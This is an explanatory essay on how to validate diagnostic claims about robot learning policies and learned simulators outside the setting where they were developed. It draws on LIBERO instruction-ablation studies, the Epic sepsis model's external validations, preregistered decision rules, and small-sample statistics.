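# Testing diagnostic claims about robot learning models outside the setting where they were developed

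## What a diagnostic claim about a robot policy is

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot senses. In robot learning, the program is a neural network that researchers train on recorded demonstrations, practice in simulation, or both. It takes in camera images, usually the positions of the robot's joints, and often a written instruction. It outputs motor commands, typically a small displacement of the gripper and a signal to open or close it. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) writes a policy as a map from an observation *o*, a state of the robot or its surroundings, and an instruction *g* to an action *a*. Many policies predict a chunk of *H* actions at once, so the robot briefly acts on old images. According to *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, the company Physical Intelligence's policy π0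 predicts 50 actions and replans after 16 or 25 of them, which is every 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively.

π0 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA: a policy built on a network that has already learned, from large collections of pictures and text, how the two relate. Its successor π0.5 is another, and so is OpenVLA-OFT, a faster reworking of the open model OpenVLA. A world model, or learned simulator, does a different job. It predicts what will follow from given actions, for instance as the next frames of a video, and researchers use it to train policies or to try them out without a robot. Some policies contain a predictor of this sort or learn with the help of one; Mai and colleagues class these as world-action models.

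Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the network's weights. Researchers test a checkpoint by letting it take a series of actions, each of which changes the scene for the next. One such run is called a rollout (a world model can also be rolled out, with each prediction building on the last). The test is closed-loop because the policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, whereas an open-loop test only compares predicted actions with recorded ones. The usual score is the success rate, the share of rollouts that complete the task, but this rate is noisy. Gao and colleagues calculate that a rate of 50% over 20 trials has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not yet passed peer review, finds that many real-robot studies run only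 10 to 20 trials per task.

Simulated benchmarks make it easy to run many trials. LIBERO, one of the three that VLA researchers use most, puts a simulated arm at a table and has four main suites of tasks. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout, LIBERO-Object varies the objects, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal while objects and layout stay fixed, and LIBERO-Long combines all of these in tasks with several stages. The standard protocol tests policies on tasks they have already learned, from the benchmark's own starting positions, so a high score is weak evidence of how a policy would perform on new tasks or in new conditions. High scores are also common now, with several recent models averaging above 98%.

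A single LIBERO-Goal scene can show most of what can go wrong with a diagnostic. The scene has a bowl, a wine bottle, some cream cheese, a cabinet and a stove on a table. It supports ten goals, and only the instruction specifies which one the robot should pursue. For example, the instruction may be to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, put the bottle there, put the cream cheese in the bowl, or turn on the stove.

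### The measured value, the claim and the target outcome

A diagnostic is a measurement that someone uses to support a claim about a model beyond the measured value itself. Papers often conflate the value, the claim that someone draws from it, and the target outcome, which is what the reader should learn about from the measurement.

An accurate measurement may not be enough to support a diagnostic claim, as Mai and colleagues' comparison of seven policies on LIBERO shows. Besides success, their measures included jerk, computed from the third differences of successive actions. The jerk values were accurate, but low jerk alone was not enough to show steady control, since a policy that fails because the arm hardly moves also has low jerk. They therefore added a second measure, the share of episodes that fail with almost no motion, which was 9.3% for a fine-tuned π0 and at most 1.3% for the other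 six policies.

Other sciences have the same gap. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning as scientific evidence, notes that an outcome variable is usually a proxy for something that can't be observed directly, as a school's grade averages are for academic performance. It asks researchers to define the variable precisely and note where it differs from the construct. In robot learning, a variable's role also varies between studies. Success on LIBERO is the target outcome when researchers want to predict it from an offline test that takes few resources, but a measured value when they want to choose a policy for a real arm.

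### One measurement, several claims

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested whether OpenVLA-OFT's success rate falls when the instruction changes, using 21,350 episodes, some with instructions degraded until they were unreadable. With unreadable instructions, a single policy trained on all four LIBERO suites succeeded in 10% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, 82 to 86% on LIBERO-Spatial and 100% on LIBERO-Object. With intact instructions, OpenVLA-OFT averages about 97% across LIBERO.

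The most cautious claim is that this checkpoint, in the scene with the bowl, will keep succeeding far less often without readable text, which hardly goes beyond the measurement. A somewhat stronger claim is that the policy uses the words to choose its goal. The design supports this, since the scene offers no other cue. But the 10% success rate does not show what the robot did. A policy that put the bowl on the cabinet in every episode, whatever the instruction, would score exactly 10% over ten goals, and a policy that wandered about and occasionally succeeded by chance might too. Telling these apart requires a record of which goal the robot reached. The study included such a check, which uses the simulator's own goal conditions to attribute behaviour to goals.

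A similar drop can also be evidence that the policy does not understand its instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested released checkpoints on paraphrases, which change the wording of an instruction but keep its meaning. Success ranged from 51% to 82% across models, and FastWAM, a world-action model, scored 45 points below its average on the ordinary tasks. A drop under unreadable text suggests that the policy needs the words, whereas a drop under a paraphrase suggests that it depends on particular phrasings. A reader told only that success fell when the instruction was changed can therefore conclude very little. *The Evaluation Bottleneck* includes a guide to the evidence each kind of claim needs, which for language understanding lists success under original, paraphrased, semantically equivalent, ambiguous and distractor instructions.

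When the scene already determines the task, a policy can succeed without the instruction, whether or not it is able to use language. Unchanged success in such a suite therefore shows that the test did not require language, not that the policy ignores it. In the unreadable-text test, success stayed at 100% on LIBERO-Object, but the same policy collapsed on LIBERO-Goal. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different model and a different change to the instructions. When a generic command such as "do something" replaced every instruction, π0 with the paper's own steering method scored 96.2% on LIBERO-Object and 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

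Researchers seldom stop at one diagnostic claim. *DeRail* (2026) first concludes that visual cues strongly drive policies' behaviour, because policies often went on with recognisable manipulation when the instruction was replaced with "remain still", while success fell to nearly zero when a constant average image replaced the camera view. It then reports that, inside π0.5, differences between tasks persist through the language backbone but become much weaker in the action expert, the part that generates the motion. Finally, it proposes a repair for cases in which the instruction changes halfway. The method compares what the policy would do under the new instruction and under a competing one, then pushes the motion further in the direction of the difference. This raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% in one range of switching times on a variant of CALVIN, a benchmark of chained tasks. It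 is reasonable to move from a claim about an input to one about a component and then to a repair, but each step needs fresh evidence.

### Kinds of claim, and how far they reach

The table sorts such claims into five kinds. It is a working arrangement, not an established taxonomy.

| Kind of claim | Example with the bowl and the cabinet | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses or ignores an input | The policy picks its goal from the scene and disregards the words | What the robot does when the words and the scene point to different goals |
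| A cheap test ranks policies | The policy with the smallest error on recorded actions will place the bowl most often | The order of the policies by success on a real robot |
| A signal warns of failure | The policy's sampled actions begin to disagree before the gripper misses the bowl | Whether the episode fails, known early enough to step in |
| An internal component causes the behaviour | The instruction gets lost between the language layers and the action module | How behaviour changes when someone alters that component |
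| A repair follows from the diagnosis | The policy neglects the words, so training on scenes with conflicting goals will help | Success after the repair, set against a comparable change that does not rely on the diagnosis |

The strength of a claim depends on its kind and on its scope, which is the range of policies, tasks, robots and conditions over which it should hold. Scope is easy to overlook because it often goes unstated. For example, "The policy does not need the text on LIBERO-Object" is true of OpenVLA-OFT, which still succeeds in 97 to 100% of episodes there when the instructions are unreadable. In the same test, π0.5's success rate drops to between 62 and 72%, so the same claim about "VLAs" in general would be wrong.

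Ranking claims have the same problem. Gao and colleagues report a comparison on six checkpoints for a Google robot, in which error on recorded actions correlated with real success at only 0.308 on average, while SIMPLER, a simulator matched to the physical setup, reached 0.924. (Both are Pearson coefficients, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A rank correlation, which runs from -1 to +1, measures how similarly they order the same items.) The 0.924 correlation is high, but it covers only those checkpoints and three categories of task. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck*, the simulator does not support policies that rely on a wrist camera, and later work found that it failed to predict the performance of recent generalist VLAs. Extending a ranking claim beyond the original cases therefore requires testing it on new ones, preferably with the prediction recorded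 before the results exist.

The five kinds of claim do not form a hierarchy with correlations at the bottom and causes at the top. A warning signal can be reliable even if nobody knows why the failures happen, and an operator who only wants to stop the arm in time may not care. Kapoor and colleagues recall the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between models meant to describe how the world produces its data and models meant only to predict new data well. The parameters of a purely predictive model need not describe anything faithfully. Knowing a cause also does not by itself provide a warning signal. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports what happens to π0.5's success on LIBERO when researchers knock out windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers. Because this is an intervention, it gives evidence about what the layers contribute, but it does not show whether activity in those layers could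 flag a missed grasp two seconds ahead.

Repairs fit the ladder worst, because a repair can work for a reason other than the diagnosed one. *LangForce* (2026) diagnoses a "vision shortcut", in which a policy guesses its task from the image, and proposes a training method against it. The paper treats good results on LIBERO as validation that the method weakens the shortcut. The results support the repair more directly than the diagnosis, because a new training method may raise success in several ways. A second measurement, of how well the model can predict the instruction from the image alone, provides some independent evidence. Over 40,000 samples, the improved model's predictions were less certain, as they should be in a scene with ten possible goals. The paper acknowledges, however, that LIBERO-Goal's instructions are so repetitive that models readily fit their sentence pattern.

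### Published sortings

Gao and colleagues (October 2026) divide evaluation claims into three scopes: mechanism validation tests components, physical task trials assess the integrated behaviour, and sustained operation covers repeated execution, recovery and long-term support. Their running example is a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. When the gripper closes but fails to secure the cup, the failure does not identify its cause, since the position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the motion late. Most diagnostics of robot policies begin as mechanism validation and are then used to support a claim about physical trials, and that inference needs a test. The three scopes help identify when this inference is being made, but they are less useful for deciding what the test should be, because "this layer causes the missed grasp" and "this layer's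 activity predicts the missed grasp" both start as claims about a mechanism and need different experiments.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish claims about patterns in the world, learned models, and learning algorithms. The finding that the median active sender of US campaign emails in 2020 used sensationalist clickbait in 37% of them is about a pattern in the world. Claims about a particular influenza forecaster that hospitals might install are about a model. A study of refugee resettlement made a claim about an algorithm when it reported that algorithmic assignment improves employment, without proposing that governments deploy the exact model it had trained. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their checklist for other sciences and excluded research that only aims at better methods, but the distinction is also helpful for robots. "This checkpoint ignores the word *bowl*" is a claim about a model,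 and further episodes with the same checkpoint can test it. "Fine-tuning on one goal per scene produces policies that ignore words" is a claim about an algorithm, so testing it requires new training runs. Another thousand episodes with the old checkpoint would provide little evidence about it.

The June 2026 survey *The Evaluation Bottleneck* gives four conditions for a benchmark number to support a claim of progress. The benchmark must distinguish the top models from one another, the metrics must capture the capability in question, the procedure must allow comparison between papers, and any inference from benchmark results to deployment must be justified. The survey concludes that current practice fails on all four. Only 16.7% of its 582 papers report confidence intervals or a comparable estimate of uncertainty, and 57.9% report success rates without any latency, safety measure or confidence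 interval. The four conditions also apply to diagnostic claims with little change. The first matters because if all the policies score within two points of each other on LIBERO, a diagnostic has almost no variation in success to predict, and a high or low correlation between the diagnostic and success may be due to chance.

The survey also rightly objects that researchers often mistake the type of a benchmark for the strength of its evidence. A custom hardware demonstration with few trials and a vague definition of success may be less informative for comparing papers than a controlled simulation. But the survey's own remedy shows how hard it is to put strength on a single scale. It ranks five levels of evidence from the weakest to the strongest inference about deployment: task suites such as LIBERO, suites of perturbations, simulators calibrated to a physical setup, standardised real-robot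 benchmarks, and custom real-robot trials with full reporting. Yet the same appendix credits the fourth level with the strongest evidence across laboratories and treats the fifth as a demonstration for one setup. Both judgements are defensible if scope is rated separately, because a custom trial comes very close to measuring the outcome of interest, but only for one robot in one room.

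## What makes a validation external and prospective

A diagnostic nearly always fits the cases used to develop it, because its developers chose the measurement and the threshold while looking at those cases. Researchers can test it more fairly by applying it to different kinds of cases (external validation) or by committing to a prediction before anyone knows the outcomes (prospective validation). Papers often conflate the two, but a study can do either without the other.

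A diagnostic's development setting consists of the policies, tasks, data and thresholds used to design or tune it. Internal validation tests the diagnostic on further cases from that setting, usually held-out ones. In external validation, researchers freeze the diagnostic and apply it to cases that differ from the development setting in a stated way. A validation is prospective if the researchers fix the prediction and the decision rule before the outcomes exist, and retrospective otherwise.

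Every new case differs from the old ones in some way, so "external" has to require more than just any difference. One check is to imagine pooling the old and new cases and splitting them again at random. If nobody could tell the random split from the original one, the validation is internal, however many cases the developers held back.

In machine learning, "validation" often means choosing between candidate models during development, which is close to the opposite of external validation. *EndoRSI* (2026), on policies for an endoscopic robot, used validation episodes to choose between candidate policies and separate episodes to measure how well the chosen one generalised. By the definitions above, those validation episodes belong to the development setting.

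### The medical precedent

The distinction comes from clinical prediction models, which use a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues (2018) searched the PubMed database up to September 2016 and found 2,147 published models, 120 of them with an external validation. The count is crude because it relies on phrases in titles and abstracts, so it misses validations described in other words. It also overcounts. On closer reading, Lendrem and colleagues found that some of the 120 had only tested later patients at the same hospital, with the same doctors and laboratory. Others took patients from elsewhere but had the original team score the results. They propose a short checklist for whether the new patients differ in site, time, clinician, laboratory and population.

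Internal validation tends to overestimate a model's performance for two reasons, according to Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) of the US Food and Drug Administration, in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. Developers have usually used the same data to tune the model or choose between versions, and the data lack the variation that the model will encounter in new places. The paper lists randomly splitting a single database as a common pitfall.

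The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented failure. The software company Epic sold the model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to hundreds of American hospitals. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own figures, from three sites, ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*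 pools three external studies and reports a combined AUROC of 0.65.

The gap can't be attributed to new patients alone, because the definition of sepsis also changed. A member of the 2021 team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes while the university's researchers used a clinical definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

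Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it over 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the developer's 0.83 to 0.86, so the model still ranked patients well. The alert threshold did not transfer between systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set it at 14 and another at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each site had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the result is better evidence for the procedure of refitting the model locally before use than for one fixed model.

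### Four combinations

*From Association to Decision Value* (Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique, 2026), a robotics study, contains examples of both kinds of internal validation. Its aim was to identify, before training, which set of demonstrations would produce the best policy. The diagnostic queries the demonstrator, the program that generates the demonstrations, twice in the same scene with a different goal each time, and records how often the demonstrator's first move changes. The study used 136 sets of demonstrations, or corpora, for a four-legged robot navigating in simulation.

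The predictors were developed on 56 corpora, and their predictions for the other 80 were stored before any of the outcomes were seen. The study tested whether the switch rate improves predictions once one knows how often the demonstrator is right. To pass, the switch rate had to improve the log score, which rewards a predictor for giving high probability to what then happens, and the 95% interval for the improvement had to lie wholly above zero. The gain was 0.059, with an interval from -0.027 to 0.133, so the diagnostic did not pass. This test was prospective but internal. The 80 corpora had new random seeds and scenes, but they came from the same simulator, the same kind of demonstrator and the same five levels of training, so reshuffling the corpora between the two groups would have produced an equivalent study.

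Serikbayev and colleagues divided the switch rate into cases where the demonstrator was right for both goals and cases where it was wrong for both. Each part on its own gave a larger gain, 0.104 and 0.110, with intervals above zero. This analysis is internal because it used the same 80 corpora, and retrospective because they chose what to compute after seeing the outcomes. They rightly label it exploratory.

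The 2021 sepsis study was external and retrospective. The hospital was new to the model, but the researchers used records of past patients, admitted between December 2018 and October 2019 according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The 2026 study comes closest to being both external and prospective, because the model scored patients before anyone knew who would develop sepsis. However, the researchers chose each site's threshold afterwards to reach 60% sensitivity, so the false-alarm figures are not fully prospective, although the AUROC is. A robotics counterpart is the registered comparison in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026). It extends to 38 simulators of other architectures, but none of it ran on hardware.

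Sometimes the outcomes already exist but the researchers have not looked at them. Chen and colleagues call this design "prospective-retrospective" and accept it where a fully prospective study isn't feasible. For example, researchers could record a prediction about a public leaderboard of robot success rates before reading it. Readers would have to trust that the researchers had not seen the results, which isn't necessary when the prediction is published before the trials are run.

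### Borderline cases

Retraining a policy with a different random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data. For a claim about a training recipe, this is internal validation, because runs with different seeds are interchangeable. It is still worth doing. When Serikbayev and colleagues trained on each of the 80 corpora with two seeds, the two resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.567, so a diagnostic that closely matched one might have matched the other much less well. For a claim about one checkpoint, the new run is a different policy, so a successful test of the claim on it extends the claim slightly.

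A later checkpoint from the same run is external only in the amount of training, because it shares its starting weights, data and most of its history with the earlier one. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence, but disagreement can be informative. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, and compared the settings its developers recommend with several alternatives. After 2,500 training iterations, four alternatives were more accurate than the recommended setting. With longer training, the recommended setting overtook each of them on at least one measure. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and much of what follows relies on it.

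Testing on new tasks in the same simulator is external validation with respect to tasks, and it can refute a claim. For example, the claim that OpenVLA-OFT does not need its instruction holds on LIBERO-Object but fails on LIBERO-Goal, which uses the same simulator. But the new tasks share the physics, the rendering and the code that decides whether an episode succeeded, so testing on them won't reveal whether the diagnostic depends on an oddity in one of these. The new tasks must also stay out of model selection. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) handles this well by always measuring errors on unseen tasks with the checkpoint that did best on familiar ones.

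No file in the Robotic World Model's release records which rows of the published dataset were used to train the released checkpoint. Singh looked for evidence in the checkpoint's errors, which were almost the same on eight of the ten recorded episodes as on the other two (0.083 and 0.085). A model that Singh had trained on those eight did visibly worse on the two it had not seen (0.12, against 0.075 on the eight). The released checkpoint's similar errors are consistent with training on all ten episodes, some of them or none, so Singh never calls those episodes held out.

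A reader also cannot discount the figures by a standard amount, because the gap depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Singh compared how much ensembles underestimated their errors on familiar and unfamiliar episodes, and found no resolvable difference one step ahead. At 100 steps, the ratio of error to predicted uncertainty on familiar episodes was 0.65 times the ratio on unfamiliar ones, so the familiar episodes made the ensembles look better calibrated than they were.

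Some external tests of a diagnostic are still possible when a large pretrained policy's training data is undisclosed, because the diagnostic and the policy have separate development histories. A researcher who tunes a diagnostic on OpenVLA and then applies it unchanged to such a policy has run a test that is external in architecture, but cannot claim that the tasks or scenes were new to the policy.

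### The respects in which a test can be external

Saying only that a diagnostic "generalises" is not much use, because it leaves out what changed. The table lists eight possible changes. The list is loosely modelled on the medical checklist and, like the five kinds of claim, is provisional.

| Respect | What changes | What a success still leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A later save, or another run of the same recipe | Whether the diagnostic works after training on other data or by another method |
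| Training recipe | Data mixture, loss function or fine-tuning method | Networks of another design, which may not produce the same signal at all |
| Architecture | The design of the network | Tasks and scenes outside the original set |
| Task | The goal or the skill | Familiar tasks under new lighting, cameras or layouts |
| Scene | Layout, objects, lighting or camera | New skills, and objects that behave differently when touched |
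| Robot body | The arm, gripper or legs | The same diagnostic under different physics, or with other people running the trials |
| Simulator or hardware | Another physics engine, or a physical robot | Other robots, other rooms and other teams' procedures |
| Laboratory | The people, equipment and scoring | Policies and tasks that neither laboratory has tried |

Passing the test in one row does not guarantee passing the test in another. A diagnostic can still work on a physical arm but fail on the next architecture, perhaps because it relies on a quantity that the new network does not compute. Even the smallest change can make a diagnostic fail. Singh fitted correction factors that rescaled one learned simulator's uncertainty at each forecast length, then applied them to a different model of the same robot. They did not transfer, and Singh concluded that they were specific to the individual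 model.

Using a different laboratory differs from the other changes because it replaces the people who make the judgement calls, such as when a grasp counts, when to restart a trial and which runs to throw out. A team that keeps its habits when it moves to a new robot will make these decisions the same way. Lendrem and colleagues found this weakness in studies that recruited patients from several hospitals but sent all the scans to the same readers.

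How many conditions to change at once depends on the purpose of the validation. A developer who wants to repair a diagnostic should change one thing at a time, because if it fails on a new robot, in a new room, with a new policy, nobody knows which change was responsible. A buyer deciding whether to rely on the diagnostic would do better to change everything that will be different in use.

### What has to be frozen

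Researchers who report testing "the same diagnostic" may have adjusted it considerably. Chen and colleagues advise developers to lock the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. Testing a model in a new population without adjusting it is feasible. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) cites Delphi-2M, a disease-forecasting model trained on data from 0.4 million British participants and then tested on data from 1.9 million Danes with no change to its parameters. For a robot diagnostic, developers have to lock five things.

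The first is code, including the code that scores the outcome. Singh found that the evaluation script released with the Robotic World Model gives the model each action one step late. On the released checkpoint, this delay raised the error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% over 32 steps. If one laboratory had corrected it and another had not, the difference in their results could easily be mistaken for a failure to generalise. Singh rescored four earlier comparisons with both timings. All four main verdicts stayed the same, but 22 secondary readings changed.

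Thresholds also need to be carried over unchanged from the development setting. A hospital in Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with the cut-off of 37 used at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A study that picks a new threshold at each site hides this problem from users who have to set one before any failures have occurred.

A prospective test has to define its outcome measure more precisely than "success" or "correlation". Singh asked whether disagreement among a learned simulator's five predictors tracks the simulator's errors better than the size of its predicted step, which takes no extra computation to obtain. The registered rule specified Pearson's coefficient over whole trajectories. By that measure, the correlation for disagreement was 0.14 higher, less than the 0.29 difference that the sample could resolve. With Spearman's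 rank correlation, the difference was 0.31, and its interval lay well above zero. Both statistics are defensible, so anyone who chose between them after seeing the data could have reported either a tie or a win for disagreement. Singh kept the registered verdict and described the rank result as exploratory.

Excluding cases can distort a result as much as moving a threshold. Chen and colleagues imagine two skin-disease apps with identical diagnostic software, one of which rejects more photographs as too poor to read. Some of the rejected photographs are actually difficult cases, so the stricter app scores better without diagnosing any better. In the 2026 sepsis study, a rule recommended by the developer excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. A robotics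 team makes the same kind of choice when it discards trials with a dropped camera frame or a lost connection. It should define such trials beforehand, report how many there were, and recalculate the result with all of them counted as failures.

The last item is the list of possible verdicts, which should include "not settled". Without that option, a small study with no clear result will tend to be recorded as a refutation. This happened when Singh tested whether disagreement ranks errors better than counting forecast steps, on a model with four independent test trajectories. Disagreement was ahead at all four forecast lengths, but clearly ahead at only one, and the rule required a clear lead at a majority of them. The recorded verdict was "does not generalise". When Singh repeated the comparison on 20 trajectories, under a new rule fixed in advance, disagreement was clearly ahead at all four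 lengths. The earlier study had been too small to tell, and Singh had registered its rule without checking what size of effect the study could detect. Later rules included that check and allowed the verdicts "under-powered" and "cannot be settled".

### A registration record and its failures

A registered rule is a decision rule recorded with a date before the data that test it exist. Singh kept such rules in git, a version-control system that stores a dated history of changes to files. The published record lists 35 rules, with the wording of each verdict and the time between each rule and its data. For 34 of them, the rule preceded its data, by between two minutes and about five days.

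The remaining rule governed a control experiment in which Singh added exact copies of some training examples. It was committed to git 2.9 hours after the runs finished. Singh withdrew the claim that the rule had been pre-registered and kept the entry, with its negative interval, in the table. This is the right way to handle a late rule, because the experiment may be sound but a reader cannot rule out that the results shaped the rule.

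Singh also had to amend one rule because it specified a comparison quantity that the software never computed. Singh registered a replacement quantity before calculating anything with it. Such amendments are hard to avoid, and they do little harm if their date and reason are visible.

Registering a rule two minutes before a run is enough in principle, because a run that hasn't started has no results. But results from earlier runs can still influence the rule. Singh's first rule compared two ways of training the simulator at a forecast length of eight steps, and the result was inconclusive. A new rule then moved the comparison to 368 steps, where the original developers' claim held up. Singh argues, reasonably, that the claim was always about long forecasts. A later test, registered five days ahead, is more convincing. It held out each of the ten episodes in turn and found the same advantage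 on all ten.

The person who keeps the files also controls the dates in git, and Singh reports having rewritten the history once, which changed some of the identifiers. Serikbayev and colleagues likewise describe their stored predictions as an auditable internal record, "not a public preregistration". Depositing the rule with an outside registry takes little effort and removes this doubt. With 35 rules and no correction for multiple comparisons, a reader should expect one or two to succeed by chance.

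A registered criterion can still be a poor one. One of Singh's rules tested whether the simulator's errors included more extreme values than a bell curve would, and it returned "not heavy-tailed" in all 48 cases. The rule counted only the errors within one standard deviation. A later analysis also counted those within two standard deviations and found the signature of heavy tails in 30 of the 48 cases. Singh then withdrew the conclusion that the errors followed a bell curve.

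A plan can also fail because it isn't followed. Serikbayev and colleagues supplemented their simulations with 48 trials on a physical robot dog. The trials stopped after six decisions although the plan allowed eight, 17 trials used different wording from the planned instruction, and no external camera recorded where the robot finished. The first turn was correct in 47 of the 48 trials, and operators reported 47 completions. But without an independent record of the end point, the paper considers the success rate not estimable. It lists each departure from the plan in a table and treats the trials as description only. The end point needed to be measured because a correct first move doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its target. In the simulated trials, the first move was correct 82.9% of the time, but the robot reached its target only 65.5% of the time.

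### Counting independent units

An independent unit is whatever counts as one piece of evidence for a claim. These units are easy to overcount in robot data. The Robotic World Model's published dataset has 10,000 rows, recorded 50 times a second over ten episodes of 20 seconds. Cutting it into overlapping windows of 40 rows yields 9,609 usable examples, but each window shares 39 rows with the next. If the robot stumbles in one row and the model predicts it badly, the same stumble can appear in 40 windows. Counting that one event 40 times makes an estimate look far more certain than it is.

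Singh counted only trajectories that don't overlap. A 400-step trajectory lasts eight seconds, so each episode holds two. That gives 20 in the whole dataset and four in the two episodes that Singh first held out. Even these counts may overstate the amount of independent data, since two trajectories from the same episode have a lot in common. As a check, Singh treated whole episodes as the units, and no main verdict changed.

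Training and validation sets can overlap even when they share no identical segments. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, the two sets for familiar tasks have no identical 45-step segment in common, but 12,239 episodes contribute segments to both. Training on the first half of an episode exposes a model to the same room, lighting and objects that appear in the second half.

Measurements from a single robot also should not be counted as independent evidence. ANYmal D's state has 45 dimensions, mostly joint positions and speeds, and in one of Singh's analyses disagreement and error rose together in all 45. These dimensions are related because the legs are connected and error grows with forecast length in every dimension at once. If they were independent, the odds against such a result arising by chance would be trillions to one. A test that kept the dimensions together by shuffling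 whole trajectories gave a p-value of 0.0435 on held-out data, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Having few units also limits what any result can show. Suppose researchers compare two training methods on four trajectories and record the difference in error on each. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour one as the other, so the four signs can fall in 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 equally likely ways. The two-sided p-value of an exact sign-flip test is the share of those 16 patterns whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Even when all four trajectories favour the same method, only the observed pattern and the one with every sign reversed are that extreme, so p = 2/16 = 1/8.

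This minimum does not depend on the size of the effect. In one of Singh's comparisons the four differences were 2.87, 0.89, 0.74 and 0.66, all in favour of the same method, and p would still be 1/8 if they were a hundred times larger. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random many times, gave an interval from 0.70 to 2.3. That interval had to exclude zero once all four signs agreed, because the bootstrap only redraws the same four numbers and the average of positive numbers is always positive. With ten episodes there are 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so if all ten differences favoured the same method, p would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

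Ranking claims have a similar limit. Suppose a diagnostic ranks four policies in exactly the order of their success on a real robot. If the diagnostic were unrelated to success, all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders would be equally likely. A two-sided test counts both the perfect match and its exact reverse, so p = 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test gives 1/24, or 0.042, but it is valid only if the direction was specified in advance. Six policies have 720 possible orders, so perfect agreement gives a two-sided p = 2/720, or about 0.003.

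The table adds what happens when the diagnostic swaps one pair of neighbours. It assumes that no two policies tie.

| Independent units | All differences have the same sign | Policies in perfect order | One neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A test with five policies passes only if the order is perfect, whereas six allow one small mistake, so six is a bare minimum and a sensible plan would use more. All these figures assume that the policies are independent. Six checkpoints saved from two training runs are closer to two independent policies than to six. Later checkpoints in each run are usually better, so almost anything that changes steadily during training will rank them correctly.

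What counts as a unit depends on the claim. Serikbayev and colleagues wanted to choose between corpora, so they counted the 136 corpora, not the 6,528 scenes used to evaluate the policies. In medicine, the second Epic model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and at the University of Michigan the median patient had 93 scores. Wong and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.82 there with each hospital stay as the unit, and 0.75 with each score as the unit and sepsis within four hours as the outcome. A robot failure alarm also produces a new value at every step, so validating one requires the same choice of unit.

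A small p-value doesn't show that a result holds for cases unlike those tested. Singh's ten episodes gave p = 0.002 for the advantage of one training method, but they all came from one robot using one gait on flat ground, and the models in different rounds of the test shared most of their training episodes. A thousand more episodes of the same kind would lower the p-value further but provide no evidence about a robot on stairs.

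## Claims that a model uses or ignores an input

Researchers usually test whether a model uses an input by changing that input and comparing the results with those from the original inputs. They keep the trained model and its other inputs fixed. They may remove the input (by giving an empty instruction, or zeros in place of the actions), swap it for the same input from another episode, or shuffle it in time. Some studies also retrain the model without the input. Researchers usually compare success rates for a policy and prediction errors for a world model. They can replace a network's internal activity in much the same way, but that tests a claim about causes inside the model.

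If the results change when an input is altered, the output depended on that input, at least for that model in those cases. The change alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because it can have several causes. The altered task may be impossible, since no policy can fetch a lemon that isn't there or guess which of ten goals an empty instruction refers to. The altered input may be unfamiliar, so that a policy fails because its training included no all-black images, rather than because it needed the information in the original image. The robot may also have chosen the correct object but failed to grasp it.

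Unchanged results are harder to interpret. The scene may supply the same information as the instruction, as in the LIBERO suites where OpenVLA-OFT succeeds with unreadable instructions. A policy that succeeds in every episode can become slower or less direct without any change in its success rate (a ceiling effect), while one that succeeds in 2% of episodes can hardly do worse with the wrong instruction. A small test may also miss a real change.

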